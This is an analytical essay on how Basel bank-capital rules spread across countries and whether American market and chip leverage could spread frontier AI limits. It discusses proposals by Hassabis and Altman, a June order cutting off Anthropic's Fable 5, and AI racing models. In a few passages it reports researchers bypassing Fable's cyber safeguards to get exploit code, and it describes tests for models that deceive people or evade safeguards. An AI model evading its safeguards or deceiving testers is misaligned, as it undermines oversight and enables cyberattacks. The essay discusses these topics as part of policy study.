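There is good evidence that Americans wanted to restrain Japanese banks. Japanese banks held just over 25 percent of the assets of the world's twenty largest banks in 1981 and 70 percent in 1988. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that he put the greatest emphasis on capital standards, specifically on bringing Japan's closer to the emerging international ones.

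It is less clear that the Accord moved much money from Japanese banks to American ones. Japanese banks could raise capital from shareholders more cheaply than American banks, so their annual cost of complying was probably lower even though they had to raise their capital ratios further. The Fed also readily let Japan count some unrealized gains as capital, while German officials were prepared to suspend the talks over Japan's demand to count 70 percent. Prabhakar concludes that competitiveness was not the Fed's main motive.

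That conclusion is reasonable for the Fed, but it does not refute the transfer theory, which is about elected politicians. Congress may have wanted to weaken Japanese banks while the Fed wanted a victory over the FDIC. Politicians can also support a rule because they mistakenly expect it to hurt foreigners.

Prabhakar also doubts that the United States coerced Japan. The Japanese finance ministry had struggled to impose risk-based rules on its own large banks. It could now blame foreigners for a reform it wanted, and a former Bank of England official recalled the Japanese as "willing participants". This interpretation is somewhat persuasive, because governments often use outside pressure this way. But Japan bargained hard for a weaker definition of capital, and a ministry can welcome pressure for stricter rules without wanting every part of them. The foreign pressure also had to be real for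 the ministry to use it.

Reputation explains the founders' behaviour less well. If a strong capital rule had clearly won banks more business, France and Japan would have had little reason to argue for weaker definitions of capital, and the American Bankers Association would have had little reason to oppose risk-based rules. Simmons notes that Group of Ten banks had capital above the minimum by the end of 1993, often by a wide margin. Markets may have rewarded safety, but a bank that wanted only to satisfy its regulator would also keep a margin so that one bad year did not push it below the 8 percent minimum.

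None of these accounts fully explains Germany's case. Germany already had the strictest definition of capital in the group, so it did not need the Accord to reassure anyone. When European directives later adopted a definition like the Accord's, Germany loosened its standard to match, even though harmonization raised capital requirements in some other countries.

Prabhakar attributes Germany's success to the committee's consensus rule, which gave a veto to the country most satisfied with the status quo. This usefully corrects theories based only on market size, because two dominant markets made real concessions to a smaller one. Still, the veto shaped the details of the agreement but did not prevent it. If Germany had blocked it, the United States and Britain could have applied their own rule to German banks in New York and London.

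The records also complicate Simmons's framework, in which the leader adopts a rule at home and others respond. The Fed went to Basel before it had won the argument at home, and it used the international agreement to overcome domestic opposition. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, recalled that the agency signed on for the sake of harmony among regulators. The FDIC insisted on keeping a leverage ratio, a minimum capital requirement based on total assets without risk weights, to limit what it saw as the Accord's harm.

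Singer's account fits this sequence better, since in it regulators turn to international rules when domestic ones no longer work. But only the Fed led the campaign for a risk-based standard, although all three American agencies answered to the same Congress. Singer could reply that the Fed supervised the holding companies of the largest banks, which faced the most foreign competition. Prabhakar thinks the Fed talked about balancing safety and competitiveness mainly to justify a rule that strengthened the Fed against its rivals. Either motive would have led the Fed to do and say much the same things, so it is hard to tell them apart from the public record.

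The evidence from the founding countries suggests that followers agreed for different reasons. Japan accepted a rule that its banks disliked and its finance ministry may have wanted. France and Germany bargained over the terms once they saw that a standard was coming anyway. Pressure from the two dominant markets best explains the timing, and the committee's earlier work why the final rule was acceptable.

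### Adoption by countries that had no say

Countries outside the Group of Ten provide a better test of reputation, because many had few banks in New York or London to protect. In a 1994 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which Simmons cites, all 129 countries reported having some capital requirement, and 92 percent said they followed a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Only 23 percent already required capital against market risk, the danger that prices move against a bank's investments, but 85 percent of the countries outside the Group of Ten said they intended to adopt a new Basel amendment covering it.

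Simmons accepts that these figures may be exaggerated but thinks they show a real desire to copy the standard. She quotes Bernard Fraser, then governor of Australia's central bank, who said that banks from countries that did not follow the standard risked being seen as "somewhat inferior institutions". Australia had no seat on the committee at the time, and nobody had threatened it.

Simmons's later examples are less convincing. After the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia planned to raise its banks' minimum capital ratio to 4 percent by the end of 1998, 8 percent by the end of 1999 and 10 percent by the end of 2000, although restoring the banks' capital could cost nearly 15 percent of national output. Korea and Thailand also used Basel ratios as targets. Simmons considers market pressure far more important than political pressure in these cases. But the commitments she cites come largely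 from policy memoranda that the three governments gave the International Monetary Fund (IMF) while borrowing from it. Investors may well have welcomed the reforms, but because the governments needed the loans, their commitments are poor evidence that they chose the rules freely.

Poorer countries have more reason to hesitate. A capital rule written for global banks may require skilled supervisors that a small central bank lacks, and it may discourage loans that the economy needs. In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017), Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz found that many countries outside the committee adopted later Basel standards selectively, often choosing the simpler parts. They link adoption to a country's financial ties abroad. A regulator has a reason to match foreign rules if its own banks want licences in other countries, or if foreign banks operate in its market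 and their home supervisors expect familiar standards.

Case studies in *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2020 book edited by Jones, show how much a government's political plans affect its decision to adopt Basel standards. Rwanda's government hoped to turn the country into a financial centre and adopted ambitious standards, although the banking system was small and simple. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and used its own banks to finance state-led development, saw little reason to adopt the newer standards.

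Rwanda's case supports the idea that countries copy rules to impress investors, even before they have many. Ethiopia's case suggests that this incentive depends on a decision to open the financial system. Neither case needs a threat from Washington or London to explain it. Both are also consistent with the network explanation, since regulators in poor countries learn about Basel standards through training and meetings with foreign colleagues. But Ethiopian officials could learn about the standards too, and that was not enough to make them adopt the standards.

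The effects of adoption are much harder to measure. Suppose the example bank has exactly $32 million of capital, and borrowers have stopped paying on $40 million of its business loans. The bank will probably recover only half of that, a loss of $20 million. If it records the loss, its capital falls to $12 million and its risk-weighted assets to $380 million, for a ratio of about 3.2 percent. If its supervisor lets it treat the loans as sound, it can still report 8 percent under a national law that matches the Accord exactly.

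Andrew Walter found this kind of mock compliance in Asia after the 1997 crisis, but it was not limited to late joiners. Japan had helped write the Accord, yet in the 1990s its authorities let banks delay admitting losses on bad property loans. The survey of 129 countries could not detect such practices because it asked regulators what rules they had.

This matters for the dispute over whether countries gained by following the rules. Mock compliance can improve a country's reputation with little effort, but only until lenders look more closely. If they never do, countries seeking a better reputation adopt a capital rule on paper while their banks remain nearly as weak as before.

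### Basel II and a divided leader

By the mid-1990s, the Fed had become dissatisfied with the 1988 weights. A loan to a large, profitable company had the same 100 percent weight as a loan to a company close to failure. Alan Greenspan, who had succeeded Volcker, wanted the largest banks to use their own statistical models to measure risk.

Using models could greatly reduce the capital a bank had to hold. Under the 1988 rule, the example bank needs $24 million of capital against its $300 million of business loans. If its model's estimates lead to an average risk weight of 60 percent, the requirement falls to $14.4 million. Regulators wanted some reduction, to encourage banks to invest in better risk management, but they disagreed about how large it should be.

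The Fed again took the idea to Basel over the objections of the FDIC and the Comptroller, and Germany again shaped the result. The Fed wanted only large international banks to use models. German officials insisted that every bank be allowed to, because otherwise the country's savings banks and other smaller lenders would be at a disadvantage against its big commercial banks. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder also threatened a veto if the rules made lending to small and medium-sized companies more expensive. The committee lowered the weights on those loans.

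The system became very complicated because it had to suit so many kinds of bank. The 1988 Accord was about thirty pages long, and the proposals that included internal models ran to nearly 500. John Hawke, who headed the Comptroller's office, complained that living in a complex world did not mean "we have to have 700 pages of capital rules".

The committee agreed on Basel II in 2004, but the United States had not yet put it into effect when financial turmoil began in 2007. American regulators issued a final rule that December that required only the largest banks to use internal risk models and left thousands of smaller ones on a version of the old rules. The European Union had meanwhile applied Basel II to all its banks.

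American regulators were divided over Basel II. The Fed still wanted it, but the other agencies did not trust it. In 1988 the threat of international embarrassment had helped get those agencies to agree, but the tactic was much less effective the second time.

Europe's decision to continue with Basel II shows that a standard can survive without full American participation. European banks had already paid for new systems, and the Bundesbank's president said the process "appears irreversible". The EU also had its own legislation to spread the rules among its members. But many large banks stood to get lower capital requirements under Basel II, which gave them a commercial reason to continue. Europe's decision therefore provides little evidence about whether followers would keep a costly rule after the leader had stopped supporting it.

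### The final Basel III package

Basel III is a harder test because it raised requirements. The committee agreed on its main elements in 2010, after the financial crisis had shown how little high-quality capital many banks had. Basel III also added rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash quickly. Germany, which had once defended strict standards, argued for looser liquidity rules, and the committee weakened them and extended the timetable to 2019.

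In December 2017 the committee completed the package. One important change limits how far a bank can reduce its requirement by using its own models. When the limit is fully in force, risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of the amount given by the standard weights. For the example bank, the standard figure is $400 million, so the minimum is $290 million. If its model gives $240 million, the bank must use $290 million, and its 8 percent requirement rises from $19.2 million to $23.2 million.

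The committee postponed the starting date from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The major markets all missed the new date.

| Market | What happened, up to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | Regulators proposed a rule in July 2023 and outlined a weaker version in September 2024, but had issued no final rule |
| European Union | Most of the package applied from January 2025, with long transition periods. The new rules on trading risk were put off twice, to January 2027 |
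| United Kingdom | The start moved to January 2027. Regulators also proposed waiting until 2028 for the part on banks' own models of trading risk |

American regulators estimated that their 2023 proposal would raise the main capital requirement for the affected banking groups by about 16 percent in total. Banks campaigned hard against it, arguing that it would reduce lending. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined changes that would have cut the increase to about 9 percent for the largest banks. The agencies had not issued that version when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, then began work on a new proposal.

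European and British authorities openly linked their delays to the American one. The European Commission said it wanted to protect EU banks' ability to compete internationally. In January 2025, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the British start date, citing uncertainty about when the United States would act. Neither was willing to impose the trading rules on its banks while their American rivals worked under the old ones.

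This is difficult to explain by reputation alone. If stricter rules won banks business by making them look safer, American delay would have given European and British regulators an opportunity, but they treated it as a threat. Their behaviour looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. A defender of the reputational argument could reply that banks in all three markets already had enough capital to reassure their partners, so more capital brought little benefit. That is plausible, but it means that the incentive to copy stricter rules may weaken as requirements rise.

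Simmons's framework can account for part of this, because it allows the dominant market to loosen its rules as well as tighten them, which would give followers a reason to loosen theirs too. Her idea that a dominant regulator can ignore foreign competition is harder to reconcile with what happened to the 2023 proposal. American banks used the fear of losing business to argue against it, and the regulators retreated.

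The delays also fit Verdier's judgment that the 1988 Accord was a major exception among joint attempts to raise safety standards. The Basel Committee kept meeting throughout and published reports on which members were late. Its members knew one another well and had all endorsed the package, but the American agencies still did not finish their rule, and the British did not go ahead without them.

The EU applied the new rules for ordinary lending in 2025 but postponed those for trading. A European bank that lends to a local family or small company seldom competes with an American bank under different rules. Its trading desk, however, competes with Wall Street every day, often for the same clients, and large clients can switch banks much more easily than a family with a mortgage can.

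## The case that access to markets and technology can spread AI limits

Some leaders of AI companies want governments to use market power deliberately, much as it worked in finance according to the dominant-market explanation. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the most detailed proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on July 14, 2026. He asks the United States to create a standards body for the most capable AI models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, the SEC oversees it, and it can punish firms that break its rules.

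The new body would choose benchmarks, which are tests of what a model can do, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier". Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

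Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis says the requirement could apply to models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run.

*Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, an interview with The Economist republished by the Hindustan Times, reports that Hassabis thinks America need not wait for international agreement. He reportedly expects other countries to fall in line to keep their access to American technology and the American market, and thinks that one day even China might. That is the magazine's wording. In his own essay, Hassabis puts it more gently, saying he hopes the American scheme will help the world reach a consensus.

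Hassabis also expects developers to want the "frontier" label, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have" in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026). This resembles the argument that banks from countries with a respected capital rule looked like safer partners. The comparison is imperfect because the label would show that a model is powerful, and customers would still need to know whether the model had passed testing.

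The plan fits Simmons's framework fairly well, since a dominant market would act first and let others respond. But the United States has not yet adopted a rule for others to follow. In early September 2026, its review of new models was still voluntary and the White House did not plan to publish the framework for it, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Foreign governments cannot copy the framework unless it is published.

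### Altman's forum and OpenAI's compatible standards

In a Financial Times article on July 1, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an international forum under American leadership that would set AI standards, analyse risks and offer the technology to countries and companies that "follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models.

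Hassabis's essay relies mainly on the American market, while Altman offers access to the models as a reward. That offer would interest governments of countries without a leading developer. Altman had raised the idea two weeks earlier at a lunch with G7 leaders in France. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that he hoped common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to the best models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former chairman of the Financial Stability Board, compared the proposed standards forum to that board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

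It is unclear whether China would belong. In May, Lehane spoke of a global body in which China could potentially participate, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). But after the G7 lunch he spoke of a forum for "democratic countries". In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) described American states passing similar laws, Congress turning them into a national standard, and the United States then building a global framework "grounded in a democratic vision". Such a club may agree quickly, but China would have little reason to follow rules its rivals had written for themselves.

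OpenAI's position had shifted again by September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane called for mandatory national rules in the United States and "compatible international standards". Governments would develop common ways to measure what models can do and decide in advance when developers should slow down or stop. This version does not propose withholding models from countries that stay out.

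Standards can be compatible without being identical. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a system in which national institutes would share testing methods and recognize one another's evidence. The SEC did something similar in 2007 when it recognized international accounting standards. Recognition saves developers from repeating the same tests in several countries. But it also gives each government an incentive to make its test easy, because a developer that passes there can then sell in every country that recognizes the result.

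All these proposals come from companies with an interest in the result. A single predictable test would suit a firm that sells worldwide, and a strict one might be harder for a smaller rival to afford. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems", according to the South African technology site TechCentral. He also argued that the Basel Committee and FATF succeeded because countries faced a real penalty for non-compliance. He is right about FATF, but less so about Basel, since many countries adopted its capital rules without any threat.

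### What a government can withhold

A government that regulates sales in its home market can apply its rules to any foreign developer that wants customers there. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would test individual models. A French company could pass the test and sell its model in America without any change to French law, much as Veba adopted American accounting principles while German accounting law stayed the same.

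*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests certifying countries instead. An international organization would judge whether a country regulates advanced AI properly, and other states could refuse to import AI from countries that failed. The precedent is aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. This puts pressure directly on governments, because all of a country's developers lose sales if its laws are poor. But it also punishes careful developers in those countries.

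Both methods work better for some AI limits than for others. A regulator can test a model that a company wants to sell, but a foreign developer may keep its most dangerous model for internal use or sell it only elsewhere. Conditions on sales therefore do little to control how foreign developers train their models or protect them from theft.

Access to the best models is a separate incentive for countries that mainly buy AI to accept limits. Its strength depends on what else those countries can use. In a hypothetical case, suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to a country and accepting the American limits costs it 10. The country gains by accepting them only if its best alternative without those limits is worth less than 90.

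| | Next-best model worth 60 | Next-best model worth 85 | Next-best model worth 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country accepts the limits | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Country refuses and loses the American model | 60 | 85 | 95 |

The country accepts in the first two cases and refuses in the third. As rival models catch up, the same threat becomes less effective, even if the American model is still the best.

The countries most open to this pressure also tend to have few developers to restrain. Their agreement could still be useful, since they might host data centres where a foreign company trains models, or close their own markets to untested models. But signing up thirty countries that only buy AI would do very little to reduce the main source of risk.

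Developers need chips and cloud computing to train and run models, so withholding them can affect even a developer that has no interest in American customers. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to computing conditional on joining a system of international rules. They point out that a few countries dominate both the cloud industry and the supply chain for advanced chips. Suppliers keep more control over cloud computing than over chips they sell, because they can end the service if a customer breaks the rules, whereas exported chips are hard to recover.

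The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already restricted sales to China of certain AI chips and the machines that make them. The American controls of 2022 were meant to deny China advanced technology, and did not include a promise to restore access in return for safety rules. A threat can change a country's rules only if that country believes compliance will end the punishment. If China expects the United States to withhold chips regardless, it has no reason to accept an AI limit in exchange for them.

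### The order of June 12

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign access to a leading AI model. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the American company to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier and offered Mythos 5, a related model, to a more restricted group. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers.

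Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It said the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. TechCentral traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who got Fable to identify vulnerabilities in some software and, in one case, to write code that exploited them.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI meanwhile limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners.

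So Washington has leverage, and it worked on the companies within days. But Washington did not ask any foreign government to change a law, so we cannot tell from this episode whether one would have. The conditions applied to an American company that the US government could already regulate by other means.

The most obvious harm was to Anthropic's customers, who lost a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The harm to foreign economies was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that Europeans could do much of the same work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or with open models a few months behind, and that the damage would build up only if restrictions continued. Withholding one company's model therefore puts little economic pressure on anyone.

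The political reaction was much stronger. Britain and the EU asked for exemptions, and European and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

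Chinese companies used the order as advertising. Shares in Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, rose by more than 30 percent on the following Monday, and the company said that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models.

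This evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhipu had just released a new model, which may explain part of the rise in its shares. The order arrived on the Friday of the week that the OpenRouter ranking covered, so most of that demand came before it. Price is a more likely cause of the demand. Gordon reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charged $3.48 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. The order may have strengthened a trend that had already begun.

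### Europe as a large market without the leading developers

A government may be able to influence AI rules elsewhere even if it has no leading developers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through markets. Companies change their products to sell in Europe, and if one version is cheaper to make than two, they sell the European version everywhere. Researchers call this change in products the de facto effect. Companies that have paid for the change may also want their own governments to impose the rule on competitors, and the resulting change in foreign laws is called the de jure effect.

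Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the law. They expected product changes especially from large American technology companies with systems in the Act's "high-risk" category, which covers uses such as hiring. Their report predates ChatGPT and most of today's concern about general-purpose models, so it is best read as an early forecast.

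Its reasoning suggests that some AI limits would spread more easily than others. A developer usually trains one large model and sells access to it in many countries. If European law requires a safety test before release, the results apply to the model it sells everywhere, and any change it makes during training goes into every copy. But if the law requires a filter that blocks certain answers, the developer can turn it off for users outside Europe. It can also release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, after any harm has begun.

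OpenAI's lobbying in California is a small example of the political side. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) said it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. It asked California to align its rules with emerging global standards and noted that the Code already contained many of the requirements the state was considering. This is roughly what Bradford's theory predicts. But OpenAI wanted to avoid duplicate duties, so it could also use the European rules to argue against additional Californian ones.

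Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are serious if the Commission has the regulatory capacity to use them, since it has no leading developer to protect. But a fine based on worldwide turnover can exceed what a company earns in Europe, which would give the company more reason to leave the market.

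The EU has been less firm about high-risk systems. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Siegmann and Anderljung expected these rules to have the clearest effect abroad, so their forecast remains largely untested. The delay also gives foreign companies a reason to wait before redesigning their products, because the EU may postpone the deadlines again.

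### Pooling smaller markets

Countries too small to influence AI developers alone could act together. In a Project Syndicate essay that PYMNTS summarizes in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose this for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members. These countries would admit models to their combined markets only after safety testing and independent audits, and would share testing facilities and incident reports.

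Suppose a developer earns 10 a year in each of five such countries, and complying with their common rule costs it 25 a year. If only one or two countries enforce the rule, the developer does better by leaving them, since it gives up 10 or 20 to save 25. If three or more enforce it, leaving would lose the developer at least 30, so it does better by complying.

A group of exactly three would be fragile, since the developer could break it by offering one member early access or a discount. With five members, two could drop out and the rule would still hold. But each country might then prefer to be one of the two that drop out, because it would benefit from tests done for the others without risking its own access to the model.

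The countries may also need the models more than the developer needs their business. If losing a model would cost a country 50 a year, the developer might expect the country to give way first. Cheaper substitutes would strengthen a group of buyers, because a country that can use a Chinese or French model can more easily refuse an American one. These substitutes also weaken Washington's threat to withhold models.

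### Developers that do not need permission

Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to its tests. TechCentral calls this the clearest gap in the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese companies can sell to a very large home market without competing with them. A developer that can support itself on those sales has little reason to fear exclusion from the American market.

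Supporters could answer that Chinese developers want customers abroad too, and Gordon finds their models popular in many developing countries. If those countries and Europe imposed the same conditions as the United States, developers that refused to comply would lose many more sales. This is a reasonable argument about companies, but it depends on the cooperation of countries that like Chinese models because they are cheap. It also has little force for a model that a government wants for its own purposes, since lost sales would hardly matter.

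Open models raise a different problem because nobody can recall the copies. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can copy them and run the model on their own machines. Hassabis told Axios in July that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, beyond any government's control. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, however, argues that broad access makes AI more secure.

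A rule on sales could still have some effect. Most large businesses would not knowingly use an illegal model, and a regulator could stop cloud companies from hosting one. The prospect of losing that foreign business might be enough to make the developer test the model first. But the rule would be less effective against the users who worry regulators most, because someone planning a cyberattack would ignore the ban and download the model anyway.

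Another reply, from Lehane's September essay, is that most open models compete on price and convenience and are well behind the frontier, so rules for the frontier can exempt them. But Lehane also warns there that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier and become widely available. If so, exempting them only postpones the problem. Chip controls would be more useful here because they could affect a developer before it finished training, although they would do nothing about models that are already public.

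### Whether threats drive customers away

Cutting off access may also encourage foreigners to build or buy alternatives. The Kerry Amendment prompted a similar worry about dollar clearing in the 1980s. After the Fable order, Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, said his country should become "as self-reliant as we can". Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that the order was "a great move for China", whose companies had their own chips and software despite American controls.

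Such plans are hard to carry out, because training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, and most countries would still need foreign chips. Japan first responded by suggesting that it might rely more on OpenAI, another American company. Chinese models may not be a dependable alternative either, because Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced ones, according to The Economist.

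Hassabis replies that published tests and a regular procedure would avoid the chaos of June. That should help, because customers can plan around a rule they know in advance. But the Commerce Department would keep its power over exports under his proposal for a standards body. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient.

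The risk of another sudden order can undo the benefit of a well-designed rule. In the earlier table, a country whose next-best model was worth 85 accepted the American limits because doing so left it with 90. Suppose it fears a cut-off unrelated to its own conduct, which would leave it with 15 that year while its businesses rebuilt their systems around another model. If the yearly chance of this is *p*, accepting the limits is worth 90 − 75*p* on average. The country does better by refusing once *p* is above one in fifteen, even if it does not object to the limits themselves.

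Allies may also worry about who would control the rule. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are likely to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards. Altman's forum could give them a vote, but the United States could still cut off a model without asking the other members. To reassure them, Congress would probably have to restrict that power, for example by requiring evidence and advance notice before the department cuts off a country that has followed the rules.

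## The case that the leading AI powers have reasons to defect

Plans to spread AI limits through market access assume that the United States will impose a strict rule on its own developers and keep it. Sceptics doubt this because they think the United States and China each gain more from building the most capable systems first than from sharing limits, so both have reasons to defect.

### A leader with a rival close behind

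In Simmons's account of finance, the United States could impose rules on its own banks because they had no comparable market to move to. If the rules proved too strict, regulators could relax them and win back some of the lost business.

Neither point applies easily to AI. A rule that makes American developers wait six months gives Chinese developers six months to catch up, and the size of the American market doesn't stop them. If the best systems can also break into an enemy's computer networks or speed up weapons research, falling behind becomes a military problem. A state that lets a rival reach a decisive technology first may not be able to correct the mistake later.

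Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines in 2024. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him calling an international safety treaty "fanciful". In 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all economically useful work. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced over $53 billion in investments towards such a system, and said that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

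The financial record gives this argument some support. American regulators retreated from their 2023 capital proposal after banks complained about foreign competition, and Britain would not apply its trading rules without the United States, even though the two governments were close allies and the dispute was about bank profits. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar danger in autonomous weapons, where states with looser rules might gain an edge and draw others into a race to the bottom.

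The argument also depends on how close the rival is. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in the autumn of 2026 that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. When Washington cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, analysts estimated that the open models Europeans could use instead, some of them Chinese, were a few months behind.

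Such estimates compare publicly available models. Developers often have more capable ones in-house, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) stress in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Neither government can therefore be sure how large the American lead is.

American chip policy could also change the lead. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres.

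### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Suppose a shared limit on AI would be worth 10 units to the United States and 30 to China. A trade negotiator would probably sign because both countries would be better off. But American officials may prefer no deal if they expect China to turn its larger gain into military power. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains.

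A simple way to express this is to subtract a fraction *w* of the rival's gain from a state's own. If *w* is 0.5, the United States values the deal at 10 − 15 = −5 and refuses, while China values it at 30 − 5 = 25. China could make the deal acceptable with a concession worth 10, since each side would then gain 20 and value the deal at 20 − 10 = 10. If *w* is 1, each side counts the other's gain as an equal loss, and no division of the benefits gives both a positive value.

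The Basel talks had a trace of this, because American officials wanted to restrain Japanese banks. But Japan was an ally, and nobody expected its banks to threaten the United States militarily. The value of *w* is presumably higher between Washington and Beijing, although nobody has a good way to measure it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same formula to AI capability. A state's security is its own capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so a state that slows down to improve safety becomes less secure if its rival continues. The conclusion that every state races follows almost directly from this formula, which leaves out the harm an unsafe system could do to the state that built it. Whether states race depends largely on how they weigh that harm against the gains from winning.

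### The first racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the best-known early model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

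The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs the slightly better chance of winning from cutting safety a little against the slightly higher risk of ruining a victory it would have had anyway. With *n* teams, the two balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

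| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Having more teams in the race usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

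When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8 the chance falls to 20 percent, and with a lead of 1 or more the leader takes every precaution. This supports the sceptics' point that a close rival limits the precautions a leader can take without falling behind.

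Better information can also make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close has a stronger reason to cut corners. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot watch one another and slow down together. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a hated rival, which is a strange assumption about a government that thinks a disaster might kill its own population.

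### A prize for one and a disaster for both

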